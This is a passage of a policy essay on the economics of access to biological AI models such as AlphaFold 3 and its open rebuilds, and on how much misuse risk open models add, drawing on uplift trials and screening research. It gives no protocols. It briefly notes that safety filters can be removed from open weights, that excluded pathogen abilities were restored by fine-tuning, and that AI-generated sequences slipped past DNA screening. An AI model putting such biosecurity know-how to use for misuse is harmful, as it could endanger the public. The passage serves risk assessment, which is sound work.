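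A study of AlphaFold 2's licence change would come closer to the mouse study. Google DeepMind at first released the model's weights for non-commercial use only, then lifted that restriction in early 2022. Economists could test whether use of the model then grew faster at companies than at universities, which already had permission. They would need data on patents or software use because companies publish only some of their work. They would also have to allow for the database's growth in the same period, which may have helped companies and universities to different degrees.

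AlphaGenome is a better case for comparing API access with access to weights, because its weights came out seven months after its API. If the model did not change when the weights were released in January 2026, a later rise in its use relative to similar genome models would be evidence that releasing the weights increased use.

Even so, the timing causes two problems. *Nature* published the main AlphaGenome paper at about the same time as the weights came out, and the publicity alone could have increased the model's use. Scientists also knew from the start that a full release would follow, so some may have postponed projects until they could fine-tune the model. Such delays would make research under the API look weaker and exaggerate the benefit of the weights. AlphaFold 3's move from a web server to weights on request raises similar problems.

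A developer could avoid most of these problems with a randomised trial. Suppose 600 laboratories apply for a model's weights. The developer immediately gives all of them API access and gives the weights to 300 chosen at random, while the other 300 wait a year for the weights. Both groups have the same model and publicity, so later differences in their research would mostly reflect access to the weights. The developer would need to stop laboratories from sharing the weights with one another during that year.

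Such a trial would have to be fairly large. If each laboratory produced two relevant papers, each group would have 600 papers, and the trial could reliably detect a difference of about 18%. Laboratories vary a great deal, so the smallest detectable difference would be larger. Papers also take time to appear, and the effect of a one-year head start might fade before economists could measure it. The developer could get earlier evidence by asking both groups to register new projects and report which ones they had abandoned for lack of access.

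## Who builds the tools, and how fast withheld ones are rebuilt

The evidence so far concerns tools that already exist, while premise 3 holds that wider access did not reduce the supply of new ones.

### New mice after the agreements

In the published version of their study, Murray and colleagues found that the NIH agreements did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. The American Economic Association describes this as the outcome "in this particular case", and that caution is justified.

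Most people who made new strains were grant-funded academics. A new strain brought them a publication, citations and often co-authorship of other people's papers, and none of those rewards depended on DuPont's licence fees. Wider access could increase their citations. A company that hopes to sell a tool, by contrast, depends on income from sales.

The methods for making the mice also predated the agreements. DuPont's scientists had developed Cre-lox years earlier, so the number of new Cre-lox mice would not show whether the agreements had discouraged DuPont from inventing another method. DuPont probably lost little money anyway, because few universities had signed its licence and, according to the NIH notice, it could still charge for commercial uses.

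A count of new strains is also hard to interpret because many of them were duplicates. *Use mouse biobanks or lose them* (Lloyd, Franklin and colleagues, 2015) describes a 2005 NIH survey of 4,848 published mouse lines. Repositories could readily supply only 12% of them. Scientists had remade 2,655 lines at least once, and 702 of those independently more than three times. Engineering a mouse can cost $20,000 or more, while a breeding pair from a repository costs $400 to $600. At $20,000 each, remaking the 2,655 lines once would cost about $53 million.

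Easier access should reduce this duplication. If scientists made fewer duplicates and more original strains after 1998, the total could have stayed level while the supply of useful new tools rose. The total could also have stayed level if they made more duplicates and fewer original strains.

### Why sharing can pay the first inventor

The 2009 working paper by Murray and colleagues gives a theoretical reason why openness might not discourage inventors. Suppose a project has two stages, each of which employs one researcher at wage w and succeeds with probability p. If both stages succeed, the result is worth V.

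Openness affects the first inventor in two ways. It gives whoever carries out the second stage an extra share of the proceeds, ψ, at the first inventor's expense. It also raises A, the probability that someone suitable takes up the first inventor's result. The project's expected value to the first inventor is:

Π₁ = pA(pV − ψ − w) − w

The inventor succeeds with probability p, and someone then takes up the result with probability A. If both happen, the inventor receives the expected value of the second stage, pV, minus the extra share and the second researcher's wage. The final w is the cost of the first stage, which the inventor pays whatever happens.

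A little more openness benefits the first inventor if:

A′ × (pV − ψ − w) > A

A′ is the rate at which A rises with ψ. The left side is the gain from a better chance that someone continues the work, and the right side is the cost of giving that person a larger share. Murray and colleagues print the condition without w because one step of their algebra counts the second wage even when nobody takes up the project.

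For example, suppose a product worth $100 million takes two stages to develop, and each stage costs $10 million and succeeds half the time. If the first stage succeeds and someone continues the work, the expected gain from the second stage is $40 million (0.5 × 100 − 10). Under restrictive terms the inventor gives up none of this gain, but the chance that someone continues is only 40%. The inventor then expects to lose $2 million (0.5 × 0.4 × 40 − 10) and has no financial reason to start. If openness costs the inventor $10 million of the gain but raises the chance to 80%, the inventor expects to make $2 million (0.5 × 0.8 × 30 − 10). If it raises the chance only to 50%, the expected loss grows to $2.5 million (0.5 × 0.5 × 30 − 10).

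The theory therefore predicts that openness will suit some developers much better than others. A university laboratory with no drug programme may depend on outsiders to develop its work further. Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns both Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that can use DeepMind's models. For Alphabet, opening a model might make further development only slightly more likely while giving competitors a share of the proceeds.

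The theory also leaves out how anyone pays for the first tool, which matters a great deal for expensive models. Murray and colleagues set this question aside in a footnote that mentions public subsidies and government purchases of patents as possible answers.

### What a model costs and who pays

OpenFold3, the open reconstruction of AlphaFold 3, provides one of the few documented costs. According to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*, the project had probably used about $17 million of donated computing, including around $15 million to create the training data. That figure excludes salaries, and the developer of an original model must also pay for ideas that fail. The computing alone cost 850 times as much as a $20,000 mouse strain, which a laboratory can make on an ordinary research grant. Building a model on this scale would take far more funding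 than such a grant provides.

Public grants have paid for much of the experimental data, the most expensive input to these tools. The Protein Data Bank holds about 200,000 structures. At $100,000 each, they would have cost $20 billion to produce, more than a thousand times the computing bill for OpenFold3. Public funders are less well equipped to train large models. National laboratories, for instance, often limit computing jobs to a day or a week, which is awkward for long training runs.

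Public funding doesn't guarantee openness either. Claus Wilke, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Understanding AI that academics who studied how proteins bind to potential drugs had often kept their code private because they hoped to make money from it. He thinks this held the field back for decades.

Companies can pay for large models but usually want a return. The free release of AlphaFold reportedly caused friction inside Google because it brought prestige but little direct revenue, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*. After releasing AlphaFold 2 openly, Google DeepMind developed its successor, AlphaFold 3, with Isomorphic Labs and reserved commercial use for that company. DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team by August 2026.

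This sequence fits the worry that openness makes companies less willing to pay for the next tool. But many of the team's members had moved on more than a year earlier. AlphaFold had also largely achieved its original goal, which is why John Moult, who co-founded the prediction contest that AlphaFold 2 won, called the company's decision "not surprising". One company's history can't show how much the lack of revenue mattered.

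Drug companies support OpenFold partly to avoid depending on Google, according to Understanding AI. Split among 37 members, the $17 million comes to about $460,000 each, which is less than the price of licensing a commercial model. The companies make their money from drugs, so publishing the model doesn't give away their main product. Competitors that paid nothing can use it too, but members get it earlier and vote on research priorities.

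Some firms give models away and hope to earn money from related services. Chai Discovery, the company behind the open model Chai-1, raised $70 million in an early funding round, according to Drug Discovery Online (2025). The developers of Boltz, another open model, formed a company in January 2026 to raise venture capital while keeping their models open, according to Scaling Biotech's *Open source protein models*. Boltz plans to sell services such as fine-tuning on a customer's data. An open model can attract customers for these services, but Understanding AI points out that such firms would also have an incentive to close later models and charge for licences.

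Openness is therefore most likely to reduce the supply of new models when the developer needs to sell access to the model, and less likely to when funding comes from grants, charities or companies that use the model to make other products.

### Laws that require openness

A law that requires developers to publish more could also change what they charge. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) study this in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, using a two-period mathematical model. In the first period, an established developer chooses its licence fee and how much information and technology to share. Another company, the deployer, adapts the developer's AI model into a product for users. In the second period, a rival developer offers the deployer a competing AI model.

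The deployer's experience with the original model makes that model cheaper to adapt, which gives the deployer a reason to stay. But anything the developer publishes may also help the deployer adapt the rival's model. If experience makes little difference, the developer shares everything and charges a high fee while it still has the deployer as a customer. If experience matters more, the developer shares less so that the deployer won't leave. If it matters a great deal, the developer cuts its fee to encourage heavy use, and can then share more because the deployer has learned so much about its model.

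A law requiring full openness can remove a developer's reason to keep its fee low. Suppose a developer charges a start-up $1 per use instead of $3 because it expects to keep the start-up's business next year. If the law makes a rival's model so easy to adopt that the start-up will leave anyway, the developer will charge $3 now. The start-up then uses the model less and spends less on adapting it, even though it can see more of how the model works. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap" if the early loss is larger than the later gain from switching easily.

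The trap occurs only under some conditions, and it can disappear if the deployer's experience also helps with the rival's model. Experience with protein models may well transfer this way. For example, ABCFold can run AlphaFold 3 and two similar models from a single input file.

Subsidies can backfire in a similar way. Xu and colleagues show that a small subsidy for using a model can lead the developer to raise its fee by more than the subsidy and share less. A government that pays for scientists' access would need to monitor the developer's fee.

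These results are theoretical and apply to developers that charge a fee, so they don't cover free academic models. Xu and colleagues also hold the quality of the original model fixed, so their analysis doesn't show whether requiring openness would lead companies to build fewer or worse models.

### Rebuilding AlphaFold 3

On 8 May 2024, *Nature* published the paper on AlphaFold 3 without the model's code. Readers got pseudocode, which outlines the program's steps but can't be run, and a web server with tight limits. Roland Dunbrack, one of the paper's reviewers, had told the journal that publishing without code would be a mistake. By the end of the month, more than 1,000 scientists had signed a protest letter, according to the biotechnology magazine GEN. In it, they complained that *Nature* had not enforced its own policies on sharing code.

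Google DeepMind's reasons seem to have been mainly commercial. Pushmeet Kohli, its head of AI science, said the company did not want to compromise Isomorphic's ability to pursue drug discovery, The Decoder reported. *Nature*'s editor-in-chief said the journal considers biosecurity when deciding what authors must share. But John Jumper, a senior author of the paper, reportedly said the model's benefits far outweighed the small added risk, a conclusion the developers reached after consulting more than 50 experts.

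Soon after the protest began, Google promised to release AlphaFold 3 for academic use within six months. An update to *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules* (2024) announced the release of the code and weights on 11 November. By then, other developers had begun to release their own versions.

| Release | Date | Time since the AlphaFold 3 paper |
|---|---|---|
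| Chai-1, from Chai Discovery | September 2024 | 4 months |
| AlphaFold 3 weights, for academic use | November 2024 | 6 months |
| Boltz-1, from an MIT laboratory | November 2024 | 6 months |
| Protenix, from ByteDance | January 2025 | 8 months |
| OpenFold3, preview version | October 2025 | Almost 18 months |
| Protenix-v1, from ByteDance | February 2026 | 21 months |
| ESMFold2, from Biohub | May 2026 | 24 months |
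| OpenDDE, from Aureka | July 2026 | 26 months |

These developers had a great deal to work with. The paper described AlphaFold 3's design, the experimental structures were public, and anyone could use AlphaFold 2 to generate extra training data. Google DeepMind had trained AlphaFold 3 on tens of millions of AlphaFold 2's predictions, and the OpenFold team produced a similar collection. But Woody Sherman, who chairs OpenFold's executive committee, told Science News that nobody had specified certain technical settings, which can matter a lot in a model of this size.

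The early versions were much weaker than the best current models on some tasks. One difficult task is predicting how an antibody, a protein that the immune system uses to recognise threats, attaches to its target. Many modern drugs are antibodies. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026), the paper on OpenDDE, reports a test on 164 recently published structures. OpenDDE predicted 66.4% of the attachments correctly, compared with 51.0% for ESMFold2, 50.0% for Protenix-v1, 25.0% for Boltz-1, 21.9% for OpenFold3 and 16.7% for Chai-1.

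The best open models have overtaken AlphaFold 3. According to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026), ByteDance describes Protenix-v1 as the first open model to outperform AlphaFold 3 across a range of tests with training data from the same period, a similar model size and the same computing budget for predictions. Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins* says that Biohub reports ESMFold2 also outperforms AlphaFold 3, and that the model has no restrictions on commercial use. In antibody tests, Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* found that ESMFold2, OpenDDE and a newer version of Protenix all beat AlphaFold 3's published results. Developers therefore took about four months to produce the first substitute and, by ByteDance's account, 21 months to produce a better model under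 comparable conditions.

Later developers could build on the earlier reconstructions. OpenDDE's training data included predicted structures that the OpenFold team had released, so Aureka did not have to generate all of the data itself. In March 2026 the OpenFold Consortium announced the release of OpenFold3's training datasets, which lets other groups avoid much of the $15 million cost of creating them.

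AlphaFold 3's restrictions helped cause this burst of activity. They set off a worldwide race to build a version that companies could use, according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers introduce Boltz-1, a fully open-source model for predicting biomolecular structures*. Withholding a model can therefore increase the number of new ones. Some of this work was duplication, as with the remade mice, and the money spent on it could have gone towards something new. But Boltz-2, released in June 2025, also predicts how strongly a potential drug binds to a protein, which AlphaFold 3 can't do.

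Google DeepMind's terms still limit what people can do with AlphaFold 3. *Blitz* (2026) describes a way to speed up both AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2. Its developers are releasing the faster Boltz-2 weights openly, but they aren't distributing the weights they derived from AlphaFold 3. Anyone who wants to use their AlphaFold 3 code must get authorised weights separately. A company that can't get them can use the faster Boltz-2 instead.

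### How substitutes limit the effect of access terms

In the 1990s, a laboratory that could not get a Cre-lox mouse needed at least 18 months to engineer its own, and the new mouse might still infringe DuPont's patents. The first substitutes for AlphaFold 3 took four to eight months. Their developers worked from a published paper, so they did not have to accept the terms attached to Google DeepMind's weights.

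The difference in time between rebuilding a model and rebuilding a mouse is sometimes smaller. OpenFold3 took almost as long to build as a mouse, and Lloyd and colleagues wrote in 2015 that CRISPR had already cut the time needed to engineer some mice from years to months. A more lasting difference is that one open model can serve every laboratory with suitable computers, whereas a laboratory that remade a mouse often helped only itself and a few colleagues.

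Once a good substitute exists, opening the original model does less for research. Suppose 100 companies wanted to use AlphaFold 3 in June 2024 and had nothing similar. Opening it then could have helped all 100. If 95 of them are now just as happy with ESMFold2 or OpenDDE, opening AlphaFold 3 today would help only five.

Withholding a tool also gives its owner less of an advantage once others have rebuilt it. In mid-2024 Isomorphic had a large advantage over drug companies that could not use AlphaFold 3, but those companies can now use better models for free. Similarly, a developer that withholds a model for safety reasons can only delay access to its abilities until someone else releases a substitute.

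Because DuPont's patents blocked most substitutes, the rise in citations after the NIH agreements probably overstates the long-run gain from opening a model that others can soon replace. It may be a better guide to the gain in the first few months, before a substitute is available.

Even a short wait for access can set research back for years. In 2009, six years after the last of Celera's genes became public, research on them was still behind research on other genes. Research that needed AlphaFold 3's weights in 2024 may have been similarly delayed, although no study has measured this.

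The speed of these reconstructions also gives companies a reason to publish less. AlphaFold 3's restrictive licence gave Isomorphic only limited protection because competitors could learn from the paper how the model worked. Isomorphic has kept the design of its newer system, IsoDDE, secret. If other companies do the same, scientists will lose access to the methods behind new models as well as the weights.

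Secrecy may not protect a model for long either. About five months after Isomorphic announced IsoDDE, OpenDDE came close to its accuracy in predicting antibody structures. OpenDDE's developers did this partly by scaling up. One of the model's main components has about three times as many weights as its equivalent in AlphaFold 3 and needs about nine times as much computing. OpenDDE was still less accurate than IsoDDE in the developers' own comparison, and it currently predicts only structures, while IsoDDE also estimates how strongly molecules bind. OpenDDE is therefore a good substitute for some users but replaces only part of IsoDDE for others.

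### Models trained on private data

AlphaFold 3 was relatively easy to rebuild because most of the necessary data were public, but drug companies also have data that outsiders can't download. According to Science News, only about 2% of the public structures used to train AlphaFold 3 and OpenFold3 show a protein with a druglike molecule. If the public archive has about 200,000 structures, roughly 4,000 of them are of this kind, and a single large drug company may have more.

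Five drug companies are training a shared model on such data without showing it to one another. Each trains its own copy of OpenFold3 on 4,000 to 8,000 structures from its private library. Apheris, a Berlin company that runs the system, combines the trained copies into one model and sends it back for another round of training. The combined model draws on about 20,000 examples but doesn't contain the structures themselves. Only the companies that provided data will be able to use it.

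An outside group could download OpenFold3 and copy the training method, but it would still need the 20,000 structures. Even if each structure cost only $10,000, a tenth of what structural biologists often spend on one, the total would be $200 million, almost 12 times the computing cost of OpenFold3. The experiments would probably take years.

Access terms matter more for a model like this because a close substitute is unlikely to appear quickly. Opening it could help many researchers who have no comparable tool, and keeping it private could give the five companies a lasting advantage. The size of that advantage depends on how much the private data improve the predictions. Sherman told Science News not to expect dramatic changes in drug discovery yet, and OpenDDE's results suggest that a larger model trained on public data can sometimes make up part of the difference.

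Premise 3 is also hardest to defend for this kind of model. The companies agreed to pool what they had learned on the understanding that their data would stay secret and the result would stay within the group. If a law required them to publish the combined model, they might refuse to take part, and the model would not exist. A government that wanted an open alternative could pay for new public structures of proteins bound to druglike molecules, much as the public genome project sequenced the genes that Celera had controlled.

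## How much misuse risk open biological models add

Premise 4 is that wider access caused no harm large enough to offset the gain in research. The studies of mice, cell lines and genes can't test this, because the economists had no reason to count misuse. A cancer-prone mouse, for example, is of little use to someone who wants to hurt people. The lack of reported harm in these studies is therefore not evidence that wide access to a dual-use tool is safe.

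Counting cases of harm would not have helped much anyway if the harm was rare. Murray and colleagues followed citations for about eight years after the mouse agreements. Suppose releasing a tool raised the annual chance of a deadly epidemic from 0.15% to 1%. The chance of eight years without an epidemic would be 99% at the lower risk and 92% at the higher one, so an economist who saw no epidemic in that time would learn almost nothing about which risk was right.

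### The harm that a release adds

The relevant quantity is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools, published research and substitutes:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The misuse risk that a release adds is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it. Expected harm is the probability of each bad outcome multiplied by its size, summed over all outcomes. The expected harm without the release is never zero, and it grows as other developers release models. If a comparable open model will appear in four months, the release adds at most about four months of extra exposure. Comparable models also reduce how much the release helps research, so a developer who cites them to dismiss the risk can't also claim the full benefit.

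The AI company Reflection tried to measure the marginal risk of its general model, Beam. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices had five hours to write a hypothetical plan for making a dangerous virus, with help from either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. They did not know which model they had. Specialists helped write the scoring scheme, which covered 14 elements a workable plan would need. Nobody did laboratory work, so the exercise could compare how much the two models helped with planning but could not measure the participants' chances of success.

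Comparing each model only with the last one can hide a large total increase in risk. If ten releases in a row each raise a novice's chance of success by 10%, every developer can truthfully describe the added risk as small, yet the chance ends up 2.6 times as high as before the first release. Developers can detect this by also comparing their models with a fixed baseline, such as an ordinary internet search.

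Marginal risk also depends on the access terms. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases of worrying biology research on its Claude service, all of which it had blocked (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). If the model's weights had been open, no provider would have seen the requests.

### Specialised tools and the experts who use them

Specialised biological AI tools mostly help experts, because someone without training would not know what to ask them or what to do with the answer. These tools could therefore increase the worst harm that a skilled group can cause. A general language model answers questions in ordinary words and may help a novice do what an expert already can, which could increase the number of people able to cause harm.

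The broadest survey of specialised tools is the Global Risk Index, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and the research institute RAND Europe published in 2025. Researchers found 1,131 tools in eight categories, such as protein engineering and vaccine design, and assessed 57 of the most advanced for misuse-relevant abilities, maturity and availability (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*). RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 of the 57 in a red group of high concern, 15 in an amber group that needs case-by-case follow-up, and 29 that need no immediate action.

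Developers do not seem to have held back the more worrying tools. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, reports that 8 of the 13 tools in the most concerning group (61.5%) were fully open source. The index found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easily people could get it, although a sample of 57 tools would reveal only a fairly strong one. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a commentary on the International AI Safety Report, states that only 3% of 375 tools have any safeguards.

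These ratings describe what a tool might contribute to misuse, not what its release adds. Two tools with the same worrying ability could both get a red rating, but releasing the second would change little if the first was already public. The 23% rated red is a share of the most advanced biological AI tools, not of all such tools. Zakaria lists cost–benefit analysis and threat modelling among the improvements for future assessments. The index is a good way to decide which models need a closer look before release, but a red rating alone is weak grounds for withholding one.

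The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) assesses AI tools on three tasks of increasing difficulty. Tools could already design toxins, but the harm would probably stay local. They could model a few features related to the severity of disease caused by existing pathogens, though scarce data and the complexity of infection limited their accuracy. No available tool could design a virus from scratch, and the report's committee knew of no data set that could train one to do so.

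Part of that assessment is now out of date. Chan and colleagues describe a later experiment in which researchers used the Evo models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. The researchers based these designs on a known virus that does not infect people, and later work suggests that the approach succeeds only close to sequences found in nature. According to the review, no published study has used AI to design a new human pathogen and then shown experimentally that it works. Designing a pathogen that could cause a pandemic is still much harder, because it must also spread between people and withstand their immune systems.

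A single developer that withholds a biological tool also reduces misuse risk less than one that withholds one of the largest language models. Zakaria notes that many biological tools need only modest computing power and public data, and that the 57 advanced tools came from 24 countries. Other developers can therefore often build a replacement for a withheld tool, as they did with AlphaFold 3.

The division between expert tools and novice tools is also becoming less clear. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that general AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, can now run some biological design work themselves. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Transformer, in *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, that he expects people to send biology questions to agents, which will then use a set of specialised tools.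 The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) also warns that agents may reduce the expertise these tools require. A tool that is fairly safe today because few people can operate it may become less safe as agents improve, and its developer can't recall the weights once they are released.

### What language models do for novices

Language models help novices a great deal with biology tasks done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little biology experience difficult problems from eight sets of test questions, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models did better than experts on three of the four tests where the researchers could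 compare them. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models.

The result is less precise than would be expected from the number of questions, because ten of the participants did most of the written tests, switching between the two conditions. A few participants also found some of the questions posted online. More importantly, answering a question about an experiment is different from carrying one out.

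*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading language models and the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, each person had 39 four-hour sessions for five tasks, with harmless materials and no instructor. The three core tasks, which together stood in for the main steps of making a virus, were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus that laboratories use as a tool. The researchers who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

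Four people with language models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group, a difference that was not statistically significant. People with models did somewhat better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3%, and they got further in 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show good technique.

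So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If models had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If they had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%. The trial makes a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely, but it does not show that the benefit was zero.

The trial is more relevant to open weights than a test of an ordinary chatbot would be, because the models' safety filters were switched off and users of open weights can remove such protections. In other ways it was unlike real misuse. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, which made success easier, but participants could not study at home and had only four hours of training in using language models.

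*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions that 77 forecasters and biology experts made before they knew the trial's results. Their median forecast was that 27% of the group with models would finish the core tasks, five times the actual share, and virologists were the furthest off. The forecasters also put the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, and lowered it to 0.2% after learning the results. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a future trial found that models made novices five times as likely to succeed.

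### Tests of newer models

Hong and colleagues' trial, which ended in August 2025, used models such as OpenAI's o3 and, near the end, GPT-5. By November 2026 OpenAI had reached GPT-6.2, so the trial's average result is a poor guide to how much current models can help a novice.

One reason to expect a different result is that the older models often gave incorrect advice, for instance about which materials to use. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found this by reviewing the participants' conversations in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* A lack of hands-on skill was therefore not the only thing holding the novices back. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice on the same kinds of question, but only a new laboratory trial could show how much more often novices would succeed with it.

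Forecasters expected novices using models to improve slowly at laboratory work. After seeing the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' median respondent predicted that 7% of novices with models would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% in 2030. These forecasts deserve some caution because the same people's predictions for the first trial had been far too high.

Some newer tests measure how much of the work a model can do by itself. Turner (2026) reports in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* that an outside company tested how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 could carry out, using harmless organisms as stand-ins. Simulations are quicker than an eight-week trial but leave out spilled samples, dying cells and faulty equipment. Reflection has started laboratory trials for its more capable models.

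GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends a new randomised trial about every six months and says the main obstacle is finding people who can run one, rather than money. It also calls for trials with experts. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training in biology may gain more from language models than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. If that is right, trials of novices miss the people whom the models help most.

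### Leaving pathogen data out of training

Developers can try to make a biological model safer by leaving data on pathogens out of its training. Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, excluded viral proteins from a version they released. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that both models then did noticeably worse on tasks involving the excluded viruses. This also makes the models less useful to scientists who want to design vaccines or track an outbreak.

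By training models further, users have restored some of the ability lost when data were excluded. Excluding data therefore offers more protection for a model behind an API, where the provider decides whether to allow fine-tuning, than for one with open weights. For an open model, the protection depends largely on how easy the missing data are to get.

Bloomfield and colleagues therefore propose controlling the data themselves, more strictly for riskier data and not at all for the vast majority of biological data. They focus on data that scientists have yet to produce, because nobody can withdraw what is already public. Such controls could make it easier to justify releasing a model's weights if they made it hard for users to obtain the data they would need to add to make the model dangerous.

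The proposal assumes that a model needs sensitive data to learn a sensitive ability. A large enough model might learn it from ordinary sequences, and Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that they would then have to revise their scheme. The National Academies committee instead uses data as an early warning, recommending that US agencies watch for new data sets that could support a dangerous ability and then test whether models have acquired it. This approach avoids restricting models for abilities they don't have, but it works only if the tests happen before a developer publishes the weights.

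### The case for concern

The main worry about misuse is a loss so large that even a tiny probability of it matters. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) quantifies one scenario, in which a single person or very small group causes an epidemic. His model multiplies the number of people able to make a virus by the share who would try, the chance that an attack would start an epidemic and the number of deaths that would follow.

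Righetti estimated that the chance of such an epidemic is now about 0.15% a year. If AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped people plan attacks, he estimated that the chance would rise to 1.0% a year, and expected deaths from about 2,000 a year to 14,000. These averages combine a high chance that nobody dies in a given year with a small chance that millions do. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed the work estimated a smaller rise, from 2,000 to 8,000.

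All these figures are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the higher-risk scenario is 1,200 to 305,000 expected deaths a year, and his inputs rely heavily on judgement because such attacks have been so rare. The scenario also assumes a large improvement in people's laboratory abilities, which Hong and colleagues did not find but couldn't quite exclude. Their 95% range for the core tasks allows for a success rate 2.6 times that of the internet group, or about 17% instead of 6.6%, an increase of more than 10 percentage points. This comparison is rough because the trial's tasks were simpler than making a real virus.

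Righetti's estimate describes a change in what AI can do for people in general, and a single release would cause only part of that change. Suppose an open model is the first to reach the abilities in his scenario, six months before an equivalent would have appeared anyway. At 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, the release would add about 6,000. If the equivalent were a month away, the release would add about 1,000, and if people could already download an equivalent, it would add close to none. A release that is first by a wide margin therefore needs much stronger evidence of safety than one that follows others.

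Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argued that the models of that time could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. Their argument rests on examples of what models can explain, but Hong and colleagues' results suggest that these examples don't reliably predict what a beginner can do. The argument is stronger for people who already have laboratory training, whom the trial did not include.

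### The case for doubt

The National Academies committee stressed that a design or set of instructions becomes a real danger only when someone physically produces the biological agent, and that AI tools do not necessarily make this step easier. Production takes practical skill and suitable equipment and materials. Hong and colleagues gave 153 participants the equipment and materials, split the work into separate tasks and allowed eight weeks, but only 9 participants completed the core sequence.

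Skill is the most disputed of these barriers. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity specialists rely too heavily on the inexperience of would-be attackers, because misuse may require only basic laboratory skills. Most of Hong and colleagues' participants learned to grow cells, which many experts had thought hard to pick up without a teacher. They struggled far more to assemble DNA, partly because the models gave them bad advice, so better models may help. The committee also warned that automated laboratories could eventually take over some of the building and testing.

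Checks on DNA orders don't depend on the attacker lacking skill. Many biologists order DNA from companies that make it from a digital sequence, and these companies can refuse to make dangerous sequences. But screening must keep pace with AI. Zakaria describes how Microsoft researchers found that some AI-generated sequences could pass existing checks, which led to new detection methods. The committee called for more research on screening, including ways to improve it with AI.

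Open models can also reduce the damage from an outbreak. The same abilities that raise concern help scientists design vaccines and antibodies and recognise new variants, and natural epidemics will happen whether or not developers release model weights. Nobody has measured whether the benefit to defence exceeds the added risk of attack, and the balance probably differs between a tool that predicts protein shapes and one that predicts how a virus could escape immunity.

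Governments can lower the risk without restricting models. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that in August 2026 RAND proposed nine measures against AI-assisted biological attacks, including tighter control of materials, better detection and stronger public health systems. RAND also recommended protecting some biological tools and data sets. Better DNA screening would reduce the marginal risk of every model, including those whose weights are already public, whereas withholding a new model doesn't reduce the risk from models people have already downloaded.

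## Controlled access in biology and its use for AI models

DuPont's restrictions protected its revenue. Governments, universities and companies restrict some other biological tools because people could use them to cause harm. Those restrictions are a closer precedent for a risky AI model than a patent licence, and they also give some evidence of how vetting affects research.

### A mouse study that became a security matter

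In 2001, Australian scientists looking for a way to control mouse populations published a paper on the mousepox virus. They had added a gene that affects the immune system, and the altered virus killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so the result raised the possibility that someone could make smallpox resistant to its vaccine. *Dual-use decision making* dates policymakers' interest in dual-use biology to this experiment.

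*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes the dispute that followed. Some critics thought the research should never have been published. The Australian government thought publication was safer, largely because another group might otherwise make a much more dangerous virus without realising it. Some experts credited the research with prompting work on smallpox drugs, since it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough. The critics worried about the published information, which anyone could copy, so the case resembles releasing a model's weights more than supplying a mouse.

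Secrecy can also cause harm. In 2013 scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not seem to neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence, so few other groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received the bacteria, their results contradicted the original claims about the sequence and the antitoxins. A developer who withholds an AI model as too dangerous creates a similar problem, because outsiders can't check whether the danger is real.

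### The select agent rules

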